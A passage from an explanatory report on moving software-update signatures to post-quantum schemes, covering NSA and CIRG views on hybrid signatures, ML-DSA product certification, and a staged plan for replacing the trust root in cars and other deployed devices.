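The NSA and CIRG disagree about hybrids. The NSA does not require them and tells operators of national security systems to avoid them except where it recommends them. It argues that more security products fail through programming or configuration errors than through broken algorithms, so a hybrid's extra code may do more harm than good. Users would also face a second transition when they drop the classical scheme. CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes based on different mathematics, in case one of them fails.

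The NSA's argument is stronger for encrypted connections, where two computers made by different companies have to agree on a method each time they connect. A car verifying an update runs two checks on the same manifest without negotiating a method, and the carmaker controls the software at both ends. The extra code could still contain a bug that rejects genuine updates, and a publisher that loses either private key can no longer send updates.

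For a key that devices must trust for a long time, two post-quantum signatures are better than one classical and one post-quantum signature. If lattice cryptography is broken, pairing P-384 with ML-DSA is only as strong as P-384, which a large quantum computer could break. Pairing ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-128s would remain secure. Those two signatures total 12,483 bytes, which is negligible for a large model but adds about 6% to the 200-kilobyte model in the doorbell example.

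### How quickly to change

Publishers received seemingly contradictory advice in early December. On 1 December, Ryan, of Trail of Bits, told ML-DSA users to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys was more likely to cause harm than Anthropic's algorithm. The next day, the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography.

Ryan was writing about whether to abandon ML-DSA, while the NSA was telling people to abandon RSA and elliptic curves, so a publisher can follow both by moving off P-256 quickly and staying with ML-DSA. Ryan also told those still planning to adopt the lattice standards to wait for guidance from experts and standards bodies. NIST gave that guidance two days later, standing by its standards and asking organisations to act "with both urgency and care".

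CIRG and the NSA disagree more deeply about how many schemes there should be. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient. The NSA does not currently plan to add future NIST standards to its list. A short list makes it easier for buyers to find products that work together, but leaves them fewer alternatives if ML-DSA fails. A publisher can get much of the benefit of both approaches by signing with ML-DSA and giving customers a hash-based public key to hold in reserve.

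### Which products are ready?

Publishers who must use officially tested cryptography have few ML-DSA products to choose from. The US government tests cryptographic products against the FIPS 140-3 standard. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) counted the public records in December and found that 14 of 854 (1.6%) covered ML-DSA. Eight were for software and six were for hardware security modules, the devices that hold signing keys.

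Six of the eight software certificates dated from November 2026. One of the tested modules is for Go, which Sigstore's services use. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, released ML-DSA in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later. A publisher that doesn't need a certificate could have used the code during those months, so the number of certificates understates what is technically available.

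A product that uses OpenSSL may not include the tested version. Hurst points out that some manufacturers build their own copy of the library into a program, so updating the server's copy does not update the program's. The customer has to wait for the manufacturer to do that. A carmaker likewise has to wait for each supplier whose control units check updates.

The NSA sets stricter requirements for signing with LMS and XMSS than for verifying. It expects commercial products that only verify signatures to pass a test of the algorithm. Signers that are themselves national security systems must use certified hardware, and the NSA will not grant exceptions.

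More generally, vendors are already shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures lag, according to a finding by MITRE, a US research organisation, relayed in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026). Ryan explains that companies put encryption first because messages recorded now could be decrypted later, an order that the reports about P-256 have made harder to defend.

### Replacing the trust root in devices already in use

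Suppose the carmaker's cars trust one P-256 key, which their software can change, and the carmaker wants them to trust an ML-DSA-87 key instead. It can make the change in four stages:

| Stage | What the carmaker sends | Signatures on it | What the car requires afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code for checking ML-DSA, with test signatures | P-256 | P-256 |
| 2 | The new public key | P-256 and ML-DSA | P-256 and ML-DSA |
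| 3 | Ordinary model updates | P-256 and ML-DSA | P-256 and ML-DSA |
| 4 | An instruction to delete the old key | P-256 and ML-DSA | ML-DSA |

In stage 1, each car checks several test signatures, including invalid ones that it should reject, and reports the results. If a car gets any result wrong, the carmaker can fix the code with another update, because the car still relies on P-256 alone.

In stage 2, the P-256 signature proves to the car that the new key comes from the carmaker. This works only while attackers cannot calculate the P-256 private key. The carmaker also signs with the new key to show that it holds the matching private key. If it sent the wrong public key by mistake, its cars would reject every later update.

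In stage 3, cars that have completed stage 2 require both signatures, while the rest can install the same update by checking only P-256. Each car should start requiring both as soon as it has the new key. If the carmaker waited until every car was ready, all of them would stay exposed until the slowest one was. The carmaker can keep signing with P-256 for the slower cars without endangering the others, because a forgery succeeds only on cars that accept P-256 alone.

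In stage 4, the car deletes the old key, and the carmaker no longer has to maintain two schemes. The car must also delete or update the copy of its old software in the spare slot. Otherwise, a crash could make the car revert to a version that trusts only P-256. Data centres have a similar problem with old disk images, since a server started from a 2026 image trusts the 2026 keys.

*Determinate Systems is moving to post-quantum cryptography* (Christensen, 2026) describes one such change, already under way, to the company's version of Nix, a program that installs software packages. In May 2026 the company released experimental code for checking ML-DSA signatures. It now plans to add ML-DSA-87 signatures to existing packages and build the new public key into a coming version of the program, so customers need only a normal upgrade. It will deprecate its Ed25519 signatures but keep them available.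 Keeping them is harmless for customers whose software requires ML-DSA, but any program that accepts Ed25519 alone remains open to stripping.

In stage 2, the carmaker should also prepare for the next change. It could install an SLH-DSA public key whose only permitted use is to approve a new trust root, and keep the private key offline. If someone later broke ML-DSA, the carmaker could use the private key to sign a new trust root, provided the cars accepted that signature without an ML-DSA one.

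### Devices that miss the change

A car that stays offline in a garage until attackers can forge P-256 signatures cannot safely update over the network, because a forged message would pass the same check as the carmaker's stage 2 message. The owner should take the car to a workshop, where a technician can install the new key through a direct connection before the car goes back online.

Manufacturers can reduce this risk in the cars they sell now by including a post-quantum public key and the code to use it. Those cars will never need a P-256 signature to introduce the new key. The NSA also advises buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms.

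Devices with a P-256 key fixed in hardware are harder to protect. If the chip checks only the program that starts the device, the manufacturer can add an ML-DSA check to the software that downloads updates. This stops forged updates that arrive over the network, but not an attacker who can write directly to the device's storage, because the chip will still start any program with a valid P-256 signature. Fixing that requires a new chip or circuit board.

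Hardware that can only use P-256 may still be good enough for some keys. Garrett considers a TPM that holds a key proving one device's identity. Physically extracting that key would cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, the key may be safer in the TPM than a stronger key would be on disk. This reasoning does not apply to an update key, which is worth far more to an attacker.

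Operators therefore need to find such equipment early. Otto reports that the NSA, in its December advisory, told them to decide what to do first about equipment they cannot patch. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. If a manufacturer cannot replace the hardware, it can switch off remote updates and install new models only in a workshop, which would be slow and expensive for a million cars.
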